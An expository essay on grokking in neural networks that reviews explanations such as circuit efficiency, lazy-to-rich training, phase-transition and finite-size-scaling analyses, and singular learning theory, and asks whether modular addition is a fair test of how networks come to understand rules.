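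For a simplified network, Barak and colleagues proved that gradual strengthening produces a sudden drop in error. Suppose that three digits matter, one in each of three equal groups. The network takes a weighted sum of each group, with 1 and −1 standing for the two digits, and multiplies the three sums. All weights start at 1. The gradient for each relevant weight is the product of the other two, so all three grow together according to

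dw/dt = w², which gives w = 1/(1 − t),

where t is the time as a share of the total. A relevant weight has reached only 2 halfway through, but it is 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99.

If each group has 10,000 digits, the irrelevant ones add up to a random total of around 100 in either direction, which almost completely hides a small relevant weight. The error rate doesn't fall below 49% until w reaches about 35, which happens 97% of the way through training. With more digits, this point moves even closer to the end. w grows according to one smooth formula throughout, but nearly all of the visible effect comes at the end.

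In the LessWrong dialogue *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, Kaarel and Dmitry describe the same pattern for circuits in general. At first, many possible circuits pull the weights in different directions and mostly cancel out. Once one begins to form, strengthening it becomes a good way to reduce the loss, so it grows faster until it is nearly complete. Dmitry initially thought this was almost obvious but became less sure during the discussion, because a network like Nanda's has room to learn all the frequencies at once.

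### Circuit efficiency

This explains why a circuit's growth speeds up, but not why a network that already has perfect training accuracy would replace its memorized answers. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the replacement to a difference in efficiency. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same output scores with smaller weights.

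Even when a network gets every training answer right, it can lower its loss by giving those answers higher scores. This pushes the weights up while weight decay pushes them down, and the balance favours the more efficient circuit. If the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, the network memorizes first and switches later. In a simple simulation, Varma and colleagues found that grokking required both conditions. The network never generalized when the general circuit was less efficient, and it generalized without a delay when both circuits were learned equally fast.

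As in the compression argument, memorization should become less efficient as the training set grows, while the general circuit should stay equally efficient. Varma and colleagues tested this on addition mod 113. To get networks that only memorized, they replaced the training answers with random ones. With more examples, these networks needed larger weights to produce the same scores, but networks that used the general circuit did not.

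The theory also predicts that a network can lose the rule after learning it. Memorization is more efficient below some critical number of examples, so a network that has grokked should go back to memorizing if it is trained further on fewer examples than that. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on the whole addition table until every answer was correct, then continued training on a small part of it. When that part was small enough, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell to nearly zero, while training accuracy stayed perfect. As predicted, the strength of weight decay made almost no difference to the result.

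Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and the network might end up with a mixture. To look for this, Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 of the 12,769 pairs. At least six showed partial grokking, a late rise to middling accuracy (83% in one case). Many others paused on the way to full accuracy. One network rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for 10 million more and then rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suggest that it found one general circuit and later a more efficient one. Partial grokking was rare, and the researchers chose the dataset sizes to produce it, but it shows that the change doesn't have to happen all at once.

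Varma and colleagues note that their explanation relies on weight decay, although grokking also occurs without it. They suggest that ordinary training has its own, weaker preference for efficient circuits. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) notes that without weight decay the transition tends to come much later and be less sharp. Kaarel and Dmitry dispute the common belief that generalization in these tasks requires weight decay. In most of the designs Dmitry and a collaborator tried, generalization improved rapidly before the networks had reached 50% training accuracy.

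### From lazy to rich training

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, offer an explanation of grokking that doesn't need weight decay. They trained a small network on addition mod 23 without weight decay, and it grokked even though its weights grew during training, so a general fall in the size of the weights can't explain this case.

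In their account, the network first learns in a "lazy" way. It barely changes its internal features, meaning the properties of the input that it computes, and only adjusts how it combines them. For small changes to the starting weights w₀, the output is approximately

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x)·(w − w₀),

which is linear in the weights. The random starting features may be enough to fit the training data but not to generalize. In "rich" training, the features themselves change, and the network can form ones that suit the task, such as the circles for modular addition.

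Kumar and colleagues controlled the delay in grokking by multiplying the network's output by a number α. When α is large, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the training data, so the features hardly change, whereas a small α forces them to change early. Lowering α shortened the delay continuously until it disappeared, with no sharp boundary between networks that grokked and networks that learned normally. The same happened in the type of transformer Nanda and colleagues studied.

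The features may be changing even at the start of training. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) studied each network's final layer, which turns features into answers, separately from the rest of the network. They measured how easily the features could be sorted by correct answer and compared the network's own final layer with a new one fitted to the same features. In modular addition, rearrangements and the odd-or-even task, the features improved gradually from early in training, but the final layer adapted to the training examples faster. Chou and colleagues therefore reject the idea of a sudden switch from lazy to rich training.

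They also question a handwritten-digit experiment from *Omnigrok*, one of the examples of grokking beyond arithmetic. They found that its unusual training set-up first made the features worse, and that the later improvement in test accuracy was largely a recovery from this damage.

The size of the weights still seems to matter in many experiments. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) derives a delay roughly proportional to

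(1/γ)·log(V_mem / V_post),

where V_mem and V_post are the sums of squared weights after memorization and after generalization, and γ is the rate at which training shrinks them. At the settings Nanda and colleagues used, weight decay alone would shrink the sum by about 0.2% per step, so a tenfold reduction would take about 1,150 steps. The loss resists some of this shrinkage, which makes real delays longer. If the memorizing solution doesn't have larger weights, the formula gives no delay, and the same study found none in an odd-or-even task where this was the case. Still, *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) considers it unclear whether the size of the weights causes the delay or only accompanies it.

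### Removing the delay

A long plateau does not seem to be a necessary stage in finding a rule, because changing the network can remove it. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, removed it by rescaling every internal vector to length 1, so that the network could store information only in the vectors' directions, and by limiting the size of the output scores. The table gives the average number of epochs before networks generalized, over ten runs each. The constrained networks had no weight decay.

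| Task | Ordinary network | Constrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Addition mod 113, slow learning rate | 54,160 | 2,480 |
| Addition mod 113, learning rate six times higher | 7,800 | 820 |
| Multiplication mod 113 (first reaching 95%) | 28,220 | 2,200 |
| Rearrangements of five objects | 39,900 (eight of ten runs) | never within 100,000 |

In the constrained addition networks, training and test accuracy rose together from the start. These networks still used the same kind of trigonometric method, and keeping only their five strongest frequencies preserved more than 99% of their accuracy. Forcing the network to give every input equal attention also removed the delay in test accuracy for addition.

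The failure on rearrangements shows that the constraint doesn't help on every task. It helps when the solution consists of circles, where direction contains all the information. In effect, Yildirim used knowledge of the answer to design a network that would learn it quickly.

These experiments explain the delay better than the speed of the change. A constrained network went from chance to near-perfect accuracy in 820 epochs, which is faster than Nanda's network improved during cleanup, although the two used different settings. When Nanda and colleagues used enough data to remove the delay, training and test loss both still fell sharply after some time. A change can therefore be rapid without being delayed, and the threshold view requires only that it be rapid.

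The delay also depends on the network's size and the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats grokking as a race between memorization and generalization, and finds that the range of network sizes with a consistent delay shrinks as the modulus grows. For moduli of 193, 197 and 199, no network size tested had a delay in all ten runs.

### Misaligned low-loss regions

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, propose a more general explanation. They treat each possible setting of the weights as a point in space. One region of this space has low training loss, and another has low validation loss. Training moves the network into the first region. The network generalizes at once if the two regions largely coincide, but if they overlap only in places, it may move through the first region for a long time before it reaches the overlap.

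They tested this by changing only how they divided the table for addition mod 97. They put each sum and its swapped version, such as 5 + 4 and 4 + 5, in the same half. The training set still contained about half the table, but the networks never grokked in ten runs with different splits. When they let more of these pairs fall into different halves, grokking gradually returned.

The altered split contains less information than its size suggests. A random half of the table includes at least one version of about 75% of all sums, counting 5 + 4 and 4 + 5 as the same sum, while the altered split includes only 50%. Tian and colleagues conclude that the number of examples matters less than how much information they provide about the task. They regard grokking as a sign that a network has too little data for its size, not that it has a hidden ability.

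The experiment is more convincing than the claim to have found the root cause. A network that has memorized its training data has, by definition, a low training loss and a high validation loss, so it must be in the part of the training region outside the overlap. Saying that the regions are misaligned restates this fact without explaining it. Tian and colleagues also can't measure the regions directly, so they estimate the alignment from how networks behave at different learning rates and weight decay strengths.

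Their failed runs do expose a weakness in frequency-based progress measures. A few frequencies stood out slightly in these networks, as if the trigonometric method were forming, even though validation accuracy never rose. The pattern was much weaker than in a network that had grokked, but someone watching it during training could have mistaken it for progress.

### Which circuit decides the answer

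A defender of the threshold view can accept that the general circuit grows smoothly and still argue that the network changes suddenly, because the change that matters comes when the circuit starts to determine the network's answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, likewise links the jump to a transition from the memorizing solution to the completed general one.

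Accuracy could rise suddenly even if the general circuit and memorization both change at a constant rate from the start of training. Suppose that, for an unseen pair, the general circuit adds g points to the right answer while leftover memorization adds m points to a wrong one. The network answers correctly once g is greater than m. Let g rise from 0 by one point every 1,000 steps, while m falls at the same rate from a starting value between 9 and 11, depending on the pair. The first pairs switch to the right answer at step 4,500 and the last at step 5,500, so accuracy goes from 0 to 100% in 1,000 steps.

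Varma and colleagues observed a similar lag in one of their networks. By step 1,500, the general circuit contributed more than memorization did to the scores of the correct answers. Test loss began to fall only at step 3,500, and the network generalized well by step 6,000. Their measure tends to overstate the strength of the general circuit, so the true lag may have been shorter.

The defender's reply is therefore sound for test answers. On the training pairs, however, the two circuits support the same answers, so neither has to outweigh the other, and the network's reliance on the general method grows over thousands of epochs, as the rise in excluded loss shows. The change is sudden only where the circuits disagree, and even there it happens pair by pair. In the calculation, accuracy would take 8,000 steps to rise instead of 1,000 if m started anywhere between 2 and 18.

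Whether the network comes to understand addition suddenly then depends on what we count as understanding. If having a general method is enough, understanding develops gradually during circuit formation. If the network must also use that method to answer new questions, understanding comes later and more quickly. People, too, can know a principle and still answer without using it. But the late change mostly removes interference with a method the network has already learned, so it is a smaller change than the threshold view implies.

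Varma and colleagues also say the change is sharp because modular addition is special in having no circuits of intermediate quality between memorization and the general method. In a task with many such circuits, the network could move from each to a slightly better one, and its test accuracy would rise gradually.

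## Whether the change is a phase transition in the physicist's sense

If there is no intermediate state between memorization and the general method, a fully trained network should be in one state or the other, just as water at ordinary pressure is either liquid or steam. The boundary between the two states could be a true phase transition or a steep crossover, and we can't determine which from one steep curve.

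Suppose that networks trained on addition mod 97 go from almost no correct test answers to almost all correct as the share of the addition table used for training rises from 35% to 45%. This curve alone can't show whether the change is a phase transition, because that depends on how the width of the rise changes as the modulus grows. If the width shrinks from ten percentage points to five when the modulus doubles, and to 2.5 when it doubles again, it is heading for zero and the change is a phase transition. If it shrinks only to eight points and then to seven and a half, it is settling at a fixed width and the change is a crossover.

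Physicists call this kind of comparison finite-size scaling. Near a continuous transition, they expect an order parameter m to depend on the control parameter f and the size p as

m(f, p) = p^(−β/ν) · F[(f − f_c) · p^(1/ν)],

where f_c is the critical value, F is a single curve shared by all sizes, and β and ν are constants called critical exponents. The factor p^(1/ν) magnifies every distance from f_c, so a larger system passes through the same curve over a narrower range of f. With ν = 1, doubling p halves the width.

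### Bi and colleagues' test

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied this method to modular addition. They used p as the system size because increasing it gives the same network more of the same problem, while making the network wider or deeper would create a different learning system. They used only prime values of p, since a composite modulus contains smaller groups that could change the task. The control parameter f was the share of the table used for training.

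For the order parameter, they gave each network pairs it hadn't trained on and recorded the activity in its last hidden layer. This activity can vary along 128 independent directions. They calculated the share of the total variance along each direction, ranked the shares from s₁ down to s₁₂₈, and compared the five largest with the rest:

m = log[(s₁ + … + s₅) / (s₆ + … + s₁₂₈)].

They call this the spectral head-tail contrast. It is 0 if the top five directions account for half the variance, 2.2 if they account for 90%, and 4.6 for 99%. A network that represents numbers with a few circles should score higher than one that has only memorized, because its activity is concentrated in fewer directions. Bi and colleagues averaged m over the last 40 measurements of each run, so the value describes the network late in training.

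Their first sweep covered 13 primes and ten training shares, with 50 runs for each combination. Runs within a combination shared the same training pairs but differed in random starting weights and chance variation during training. As p increased, m rose more steeply with the training share. Bi and colleagues then looked for two further signs of a transition.

One was a common crossing point. For each p and f, they calculated a version of the Binder cumulant,

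U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²),

where the angle brackets are averages over the 50 runs. At f = f_c, the scaling formula gives every size the same curve value F[0], and the factor p^(−β/ν) cancels because m appears to the fourth power both above and below the line. If the formula holds, the curves of U for different sizes should therefore all cross at f_c. They did cross near a common value, at a training share of about 39%.

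The other sign was growth in fluctuations. Near a continuous phase transition, a system becomes extremely sensitive to small disturbances. This sensitivity is called the susceptibility, and its peak grows without limit as the system gets larger, but in a crossover the peak levels off. Bi and colleagues used the variance of m between runs as a stand-in for the susceptibility and compared two curves for its peak: a power law in p, which keeps growing, and 1 − e^(−bp), which levels off.

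They compared the curves by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalizes errors and adjustable constants. Both curves have two constants, so only the errors affect the comparison. The power law fit better, with an AIC lower by 11.4 in the first sweep and by 16.8 in a denser sweep around the critical share. If each prime contributed one peak, these gaps mean that the levelling curve's total squared error was about 2.4 times the power law's in the first sweep and 16 times in the second.

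| | First sweep | Denser sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 13, from 53 to 251 | 6, from 149 to 397 |
| Training shares | 10, from 15% to 80% | 11, from 36% to 46% |
| Runs | 6,500 | 3,300 |
| Critical share f_c | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| AIC difference in favour of a transition | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest U, extrapolated to infinite p | 0.001 ± 0.157 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

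The last row concerns the order of the transition. In a first-order transition, such as boiling, the order parameter jumps. In a continuous one, such as iron losing its magnetization, it changes without a jump. At a first-order boundary, some runs might end up organized and the others not. If a share q of the runs had a high m and the rest were near zero, U would be 1 − 1/(3q), which is negative when q is below a third. A value of −0.67 would mean that one run in five was organized. But Bi and colleagues found that the runs for the largest primes formed one continuous group, so they left the order of the transition unresolved.

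### How strong the evidence is

The evidence against a crossover is weaker than the AIC figures suggest, because the comparison rules out only one simple kind. The curve 1 − e^(−bp) can't grow faster than in proportion to p. If the fluctuations grew faster than that between p = 53 and p = 397, the power law would fit better even if the fluctuations stopped growing at p = 2,000. The variance between runs is also only a proxy for a physical susceptibility. Since m has no upper limit and was higher for larger primes, the variance could have grown partly because the values of m were larger overall.

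Bi and colleagues kept only the main cluster of crossings between pairs of curves, which makes the spread look smaller. Using the top three directions instead of the top five led to the same conclusion, but using the top ten weakened the signal. This is a slight problem because the addition network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used ten directions.

The network's size is another problem. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) found that larger networks need less data to generalize. Bi and colleagues kept the network fixed, so a larger p also meant a smaller network relative to its task. They acknowledge that the network's capacity could become the limiting factor at much larger p. Ootani used much smaller transformers and found that the share of the table needed for grokking depended mostly on p, which also makes it less safe to assume a common critical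 share.

Bi and colleagues tried to measure critical exponents and failed. Their estimates of 1/ν ranged from 0.5 to 3.0, depending on which sizes they compared. Over their whole range of primes, a value of 0.5 would mean that the transition narrows by a factor of about 2.7, and 3.0 would mean a factor of about 420. The rise clearly sharpens with p, and a phase transition is a reasonable explanation, but the experiment can't show how the sharpening continues beyond p = 397.

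### The amount of data and the moment of learning

If this is a true phase transition, it occurs as the amount of data changes. Bi and colleagues compared networks late in training, so a sharp boundary at 40% would mean that networks trained on 38% and 42% of the table end up organized differently. We still wouldn't know whether a network trained on 42% reorganizes in 100 steps or 10,000. In Liu and colleagues' theory of addition, for example, the change was abrupt as the amount of data varied but gradual over the course of training.

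Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, used training time as the control parameter and the sum of the squared weights as the order parameter. They trained 30 two-layer networks on half the table for addition mod 97, then repeated the experiment with other moduli, seven in all, and recorded when each run reached 50% test accuracy. The spread in these times, relative to their average, shrank roughly as p^(−0.71), where p is the modulus, so doubling p would cut it by about 39%.

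This shows that the timing of the change varies less between runs when p is larger, but not that the change takes less time within a run. If every run improved gradually between epochs 100 and 200 in exactly the same way, the spread would be zero even though the change took 100 epochs in each run.

Chen and colleagues also estimated five critical exponents by renormalization, a technique that merges neighbouring parts of a system and tracks how the connections between them change. The estimates agreed with direct measurements to within 10%, but all five come from only two fitted numbers. Neurons also have no natural neighbours, so they had to be arranged in a line by how strongly they interact, and the closest pairs were only about twice as strongly connected as the most distant. Chen and colleagues placed the transition at epoch 145, where accuracy rose fastest, although the fluctuations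 in the weights peaked at epoch 118. They acknowledge that a collection of separate training runs is not a system in thermal equilibrium, and present their account as an effective description.

In *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, Wang (2026) instead used the number of weights, N, as the size. Wang let large training corrections spill over to other weights and measured how far these cascades spread. The largest cascade grew roughly as N^0.90 before the networks learned the task and N^1.20 afterwards. But the networks trained on all four of the task's possible inputs, so there were no unseen cases to generalize to. In a companion paper, *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026), Wang applied the measure to addition mod 59 and found that the exponent changed continuously during training, so its passing 1 isn't in itself a singularity.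 These papers all use the term "phase transition", but they enlarge different things and measure different order parameters, so their results don't confirm one another.

### Rubin and colleagues' first-order theory

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, derived a transition mathematically. They considered networks trained with weight decay and small random disturbances until the weights settle into a stable distribution. For each neuron, they tracked a quantity Φ, which measures how strongly its weights have picked up a useful feature of the task. In modular addition, the feature is a wave of a particular frequency. The probability of a given Φ is roughly proportional to

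e^(−d·S(Φ)),

where d represents the size of the system and S is a curve whose low points are the most probable values.

S has a valley at Φ = 0, where the neuron does not respond to the feature, and it can have another at a higher value of Φ, where the neuron has learned it. Suppose the second valley is 0.05 higher than the first. If d is 20, the bottom of the second valley is 0.37 times as probable as the bottom of the first. If d is 400, it is about two billionths as probable. So when more data or less noise lowers the second valley below the first, neurons shift gradually in a small system and abruptly in a very large one. The transition is first-order because the two valleys are separate.

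But the neurons don't all switch together. Once some have learned the feature, the network's error falls, which weakens the pressure on the others to learn it. Rubin and colleagues compare this to compressing water vapour. The first droplets relieve the pressure, so liquid and vapour coexist until further compression turns all the vapour to liquid. For addition mod 401 with 1,000 neurons, they calculate that this mixed phase starts at a noise level of about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175. The onset is sharp, but much of the learning is spread across this range, over which the error shrinks by 30%.

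This could explain why Bi and colleagues found no separate groups of runs. In a mixed phase, every network contains both kinds of neuron, so the networks needn't divide into two groups.

For modular addition, Rubin and colleagues assumed that the network trains on the whole table, and they added an unusual penalty on the weights to make the equations solvable. Their approximation removes the gap between training and test performance, so it is better at explaining how features form than how memorization ends. The figures for addition come from solving equations, but for a different task, learning a cubic formula, they trained ensembles of 200 networks. There they found that the change became sharper as they scaled up the network, the inputs and the data together.

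*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* cites this theory as the strongest justification for describing sudden changes during training as phase transitions. But Rubin and colleagues' control parameters are data, noise and network width, not training time.

### A switch from position to content

In *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) found a sharp threshold in a simplified attention layer. Such a layer can weight one word's influence on another by the words' positions or by their content. In the model, each sentence has two words, each a list of d random numbers. The layer learns from n sentences to imitate a target that combines the words partly by position and partly by content.

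Cui and colleagues let n and d grow without limit while keeping the ratio α = n/d fixed, which gives the model the infinite-size limit that an ordinary grokking experiment lacks. Below a critical value of α, the layer's learned weights in the lowest-loss solution overlap only with the markers for word position, and above it they overlap only with the target's own content weights. The more the target depends on position, the more data the layer needs before the content solution has the lower loss. Simulation results came closer to the theory as n and d increased.

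Below this threshold, a purely positional model did better than the attention layer. The layer overtook it only at a second threshold, which was never lower than the first in the cases Cui and colleagues tried. The layer's best mechanism can therefore change before the layer outperforms the simpler model.

However, the theory identifies the solution with the lowest loss, which training may not find. In the main simulations, Cui and colleagues started the layer near the solution they expected. For the content solution, they started from the target's weights, which wouldn't be available when training a real network. From random starting weights, training could reach either solution or get stuck in another.

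Popular coverage blurred this distinction. ScienceBlog's *AI Language Models Learn Like Children, Then Flip a Switch* quotes Cui as saying that the strategy shifts abruptly "if training continues and the network receives enough data". The threshold is an amount of data, but readers could easily picture a switch during a single training run. The article also describes the new strategy as "meaning-based comprehension", but in the paper "semantic" means only that attention depends on the words' content. Those words are lists of random numbers that refer to nothing, so Bender and Koller wouldn't count this as learning meaning.

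### Phases in singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, defines a phase without reference to temperature or physical particles. The definition starts from the probability of each possible setting of a network's weights, given the training data. A phase is a region of settings, around one kind of solution, that holds a substantial part of this probability. A phase transition is a sudden shift of probability from one region to another as a control parameter, such as the number of training examples n, changes.

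As Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues explain in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), the most probable region is the one with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

nL + λ log n.

Here L is the average training loss at the region's best point. The local learning coefficient λ measures how precisely the weights must be set. The volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the best shrinks roughly as ε^λ, so a low λ means many settings work almost equally well.

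Suppose a crude solution has L = 0.1 and λ = 10, and an exact one has L = 0 and λ = 50. With 1,000 examples, their free energies are about 169 and 345, so the crude solution is far more probable. With 10,000 examples, they are about 1,092 and 461, so the exact solution is far more probable. The free energies are equal at about 3,230 examples. Both change smoothly, but the preferred solution changes abruptly around that point, where fewer than 120 additional examples move the odds from about 150 to 1 in favour of the crude solution to 150 to 1 against it.

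In grokking, by contrast, the number of examples stays the same and both solutions fit the training data. L is therefore about equal for both, and the solution with the lower λ is more probable throughout training. If the general method has the lower λ, a network that groks moves late to a region that was already more probable. This is more like supercooled water than boiling water, because supercooled water can stay liquid well below 0 °C, where ice is the stable phase, and then freeze suddenly without any further change in temperature. The theory identifies the stable phase but doesn't predict how long the network will take to reach it.

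Cullen and colleagues used only the training data to estimate λ while a two-layer network learned to add mod 53. Averaged over 100 runs, λ rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen pairs increased, while training accuracy hardly changed. This fall in λ continued for a while after accuracy on unseen pairs had levelled off, so the network kept getting simpler in this sense after it had learned to answer correctly.

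Cullen and colleagues' claim that networks move to a solution with a lower λ depends on the measured fall in λ more than on their formulas. For this network, the formulas give a λ of at most 27,136 for the memorizing solution and 80,896 for the general one, which is the opposite of the order they propose. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first assumes that only the final layer learns. They describe the second as a reference value that trained networks may fall below.

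### What a phase transition would show about understanding

If the sharpening that Bi and colleagues found continues without limit, it would support two of the threshold view's claims about this task: that the change is sharp, at least as data increase, and that networks on either side of it are organized differently. It wouldn't show that the change is general or final. Bi and colleagues also found signs of a transition in subtraction and multiplication, at critical shares of about 47% and 43%, compared with 41% for addition in the same analysis. Given the spread of the crossings, these differences are too small to show that each operation has its own threshold, but nothing in the results suggests that a network that learns one operation also learns the others.

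A single task can also have several transitions. Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025), in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, varied the penalty on large weights in networks that recognize handwritten digits. They found a hierarchy of accuracy levels, with transitions between models that encode different sets of digits. This result is closer to the graded view, though separate pieces change sharply.

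A phase transition wouldn't show that the network understands anything afterward. The head-tail contrast measures how concentrated a network's activity is, so a network that had settled on a simple but wrong pattern could also score highly. We can connect the organized phase with a rule for addition only because other researchers have examined the internals of such networks and found the rule. Sudden improvement also occurs outside neural networks. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) describes the same sharp rise on addition mod 59 in recursive feature machines, which learn which features of the input matter without using a neural network or gradient-based training.

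A crossover wouldn't count against understanding. Water that has passed through a crossover at high pressure becomes ordinary steam if the pressure then drops while it is still hot. A network could likewise pass smoothly from memorization to a complete rule and end up with the same rule as one that switched abruptly. But among the networks along the way, there would be no sharp line between those that had the rule and those that didn't.

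## Whether modular addition is a fair test of the proposal

Much of the evidence about how networks change comes from modular addition, a task that doesn't require a neural network. Researchers can observe the change unusually clearly in this task, but that helps them assess the proposal only if the change resembles the one the proposal describes.

### The case for modular addition

Researchers know the exact rule for modular addition, so they can check every answer. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so memorizing the training pairs gives it no way to work out unseen ones. The networks are also small enough for researchers to examine their internal computations, which is how Nanda and colleagues found that theirs represents numbers as angles and adds those.

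Freeborn used modular addition explicitly as a test of understanding, training a two-layer transformer with weight decay on a random 60% of the 12,769 sums mod 113. Training accuracy was soon nearly perfect. Accuracy on the other 40% stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply to almost the same level.

Freeborn then analyzed the scores the network gave each possible answer. For any one answer, the scores for all pairs of numbers fill a 113 × 113 table, which can be written as a sum of 12,769 waves, one for each pairing of a frequency in the first number with a frequency in the second. If the scores depend only on the sum of the two numbers, they need just the 113 waves that have the same frequency in both. Scores memorized pair by pair would normally spread over all 12,769. The trained network's scores were strongly concentrated in a small part of the full set of waves, and Freeborn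 concludes that the network is "correct for the right kind of reason".

The waves alone wouldn't establish that the network learned a rule. A complete table of memorized answers would also give scores that depend only on the sum, because the right answers depend only on the sum. But the network never saw 40% of the answers, so it can't have memorized a complete table. Together, the two results are good evidence that it did learn a rule.

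Freeborn adds that much of what makes the task well defined, such as the fixed modulus, comes from outside the network, and that nothing in the experiment suggests the network grasps arithmetic in general.

### The state before the change

According to the proposal, networks start with approximate methods that already work on many new inputs, but a network that groks starts by memorizing its training examples and gets very few new inputs right.

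For about 60% of the unseen sums in Freeborn's experiment, the training data included the same sum with its numbers swapped (b + a instead of a + b). A network that had memorized the training sums and treated both orders as the same would have got those unseen sums right, scoring roughly 60%. The actual network's low accuracy suggests that it wasn't using even this simple heuristic.

A network that has memorized its training data makes no training errors, so something like weight decay has to push it towards the rule. A network with imperfect heuristics still makes errors, which training can reduce one by one, so it might improve gradually rather than in a late jump.

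Modular addition has heuristics, such as a single circle in a pizza network, but Varma and colleagues found that networks rarely settle at an intermediate stage. The task therefore mostly leaves out the stage that the threshold and graded views disagree about, when a network has many useful heuristics and could either improve them piece by piece or replace them all at once.

Modular addition isn't a close match for the training scheme in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, because a network trained that way would not memorize much before improving late in training. The essay proposes testing such a network on hard and adversarial examples in tasks such as arithmetic and image classification.

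### A small table with one short rule

The addition table mod 113 is finite, and each number appears in 225 of its sums. In Freeborn's experiment, about 135 of those sums were in the training data. The test therefore used only new combinations of numbers the network had already seen.

One short rule also covers every entry in the table. Most subjects we might want a network to understand have many overlapping regularities, and often no short rule covers every case. A network's approximations could then keep improving without ever becoming exact.

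Even for modular arithmetic, what happens before a network learns the rule depends on how well the rule suits its design. Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*, gave a network each number as a point on a circle, written as a complex number, so that multiplying two points adds their angles. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and raises it to a fixed power k. When k is 2, two neurons are enough for exact modular addition, because

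(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)² = 4x₁x₂,

and x₁x₂ is the point that represents a + b. When k is 3, every term in the output is a product of three inputs, such as x₁²x₂, which represents 2a + b. No number of neurons can then produce a + b.

Kam and colleagues ran this design 585 times on 39 tasks mod 97. The network either learned the task almost at once, with no gap between training and test accuracy, or failed even on the training data. The algebra correctly predicted the outcome in 99.8% of runs. An ordinary network memorized every task, and on harder ones such as a² + b² it generalized thousands of steps later.

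A network can therefore learn a modular rule without an earlier stage of memorization or approximation. But it would be odd to credit the two-neuron network with a sudden understanding of addition, since Kam and colleagues had built the circle and the multiplication into it.

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue that grokking has little practical relevance. It occurs mostly on small algorithmic datasets. Researchers have produced it with other kinds of data by greatly enlarging the network's starting weights. Jeffares and van der Schaar still think such cases are worth studying, because an extreme example can refute or refine a general theory of learning.

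### Late jumps without a new method

Accuracy can jump late in training even when a model's method never changes. In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) studied a model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It learns to reproduce the outputs of another such model, and an answer counts as correct if its squared error is below a threshold ε.

If L is the average squared error, the accuracy is erf(√(ε/2L)), where erf is a standard function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. For ε = 0.001, this gives:

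| Average squared error | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 8% |
| 0.01 | 25% |
| 0.001 | 68% |
| 0.0001 | 99.8% |

If the error shrinks by the same percentage at every step, each row takes equally long to reach. Yet more than three quarters of the gain in accuracy comes in the second half of that time. Accuracy on new inputs also lags behind training accuracy, because training reduces the error on the training examples faster. Levi and colleagues calculate that the lag is approximately

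log(1/(1 − √λ)) / (2η(1 − √λ)²),

where η is the learning rate and λ is the number of inputs divided by the number of training examples. With η = 0.01, the lag is about 40 steps when λ is 0.1 and about 56,000 when λ is 0.9. The model does the same calculation throughout. Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in this model is an artefact of how accuracy is defined, not a transition from memorization to understanding.

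Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) prove in *To Grok Grokking* that a linear model can fit its training data early, do badly on new inputs for an arbitrarily long time and then generalize. In their simplest case, the right answer is always zero, so a model that generalizes has only learned to answer zero to every input. Suppose the model has 1,000 weights and 100 training examples. The examples constrain at most 100 independent combinations of the weights, and training soon corrects these. The other 900 or more keep their random starting values, which cause errors on new inputs until weight decay removes them. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.001, these values halve about every 6,900 steps, and halving the weight decay would double that time.

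Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found late generalization in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that predict the output for a new case from its similarity to known cases. Linear regression needed very unusual conditions, with only two training points, three misleading extra inputs, and starting weights that gave the useful input almost no influence. The Gaussian processes didn't need an unusual starting point. In both, the effect disappeared without a penalty on complexity. Miller and colleagues also lengthened the delay in neural networks by attaching irrelevant random digits to each input, and the delay grew roughly exponentially with the number of digits.

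The delay doesn't require a memorizing solution. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a linear network on noisy data with one strong pattern and one weak one. The network couldn't memorize its training examples, because no linear rule fits the noise. They started it in a state that captured only the strong pattern and gave it 25 examples. It stayed in that state for about 1,500 epochs, and then its test error fell sharply towards its training error. However, they had deliberately trapped the network, and in a related experiment with more data, a network with random starting weights learned both patterns in about 10 epochs.

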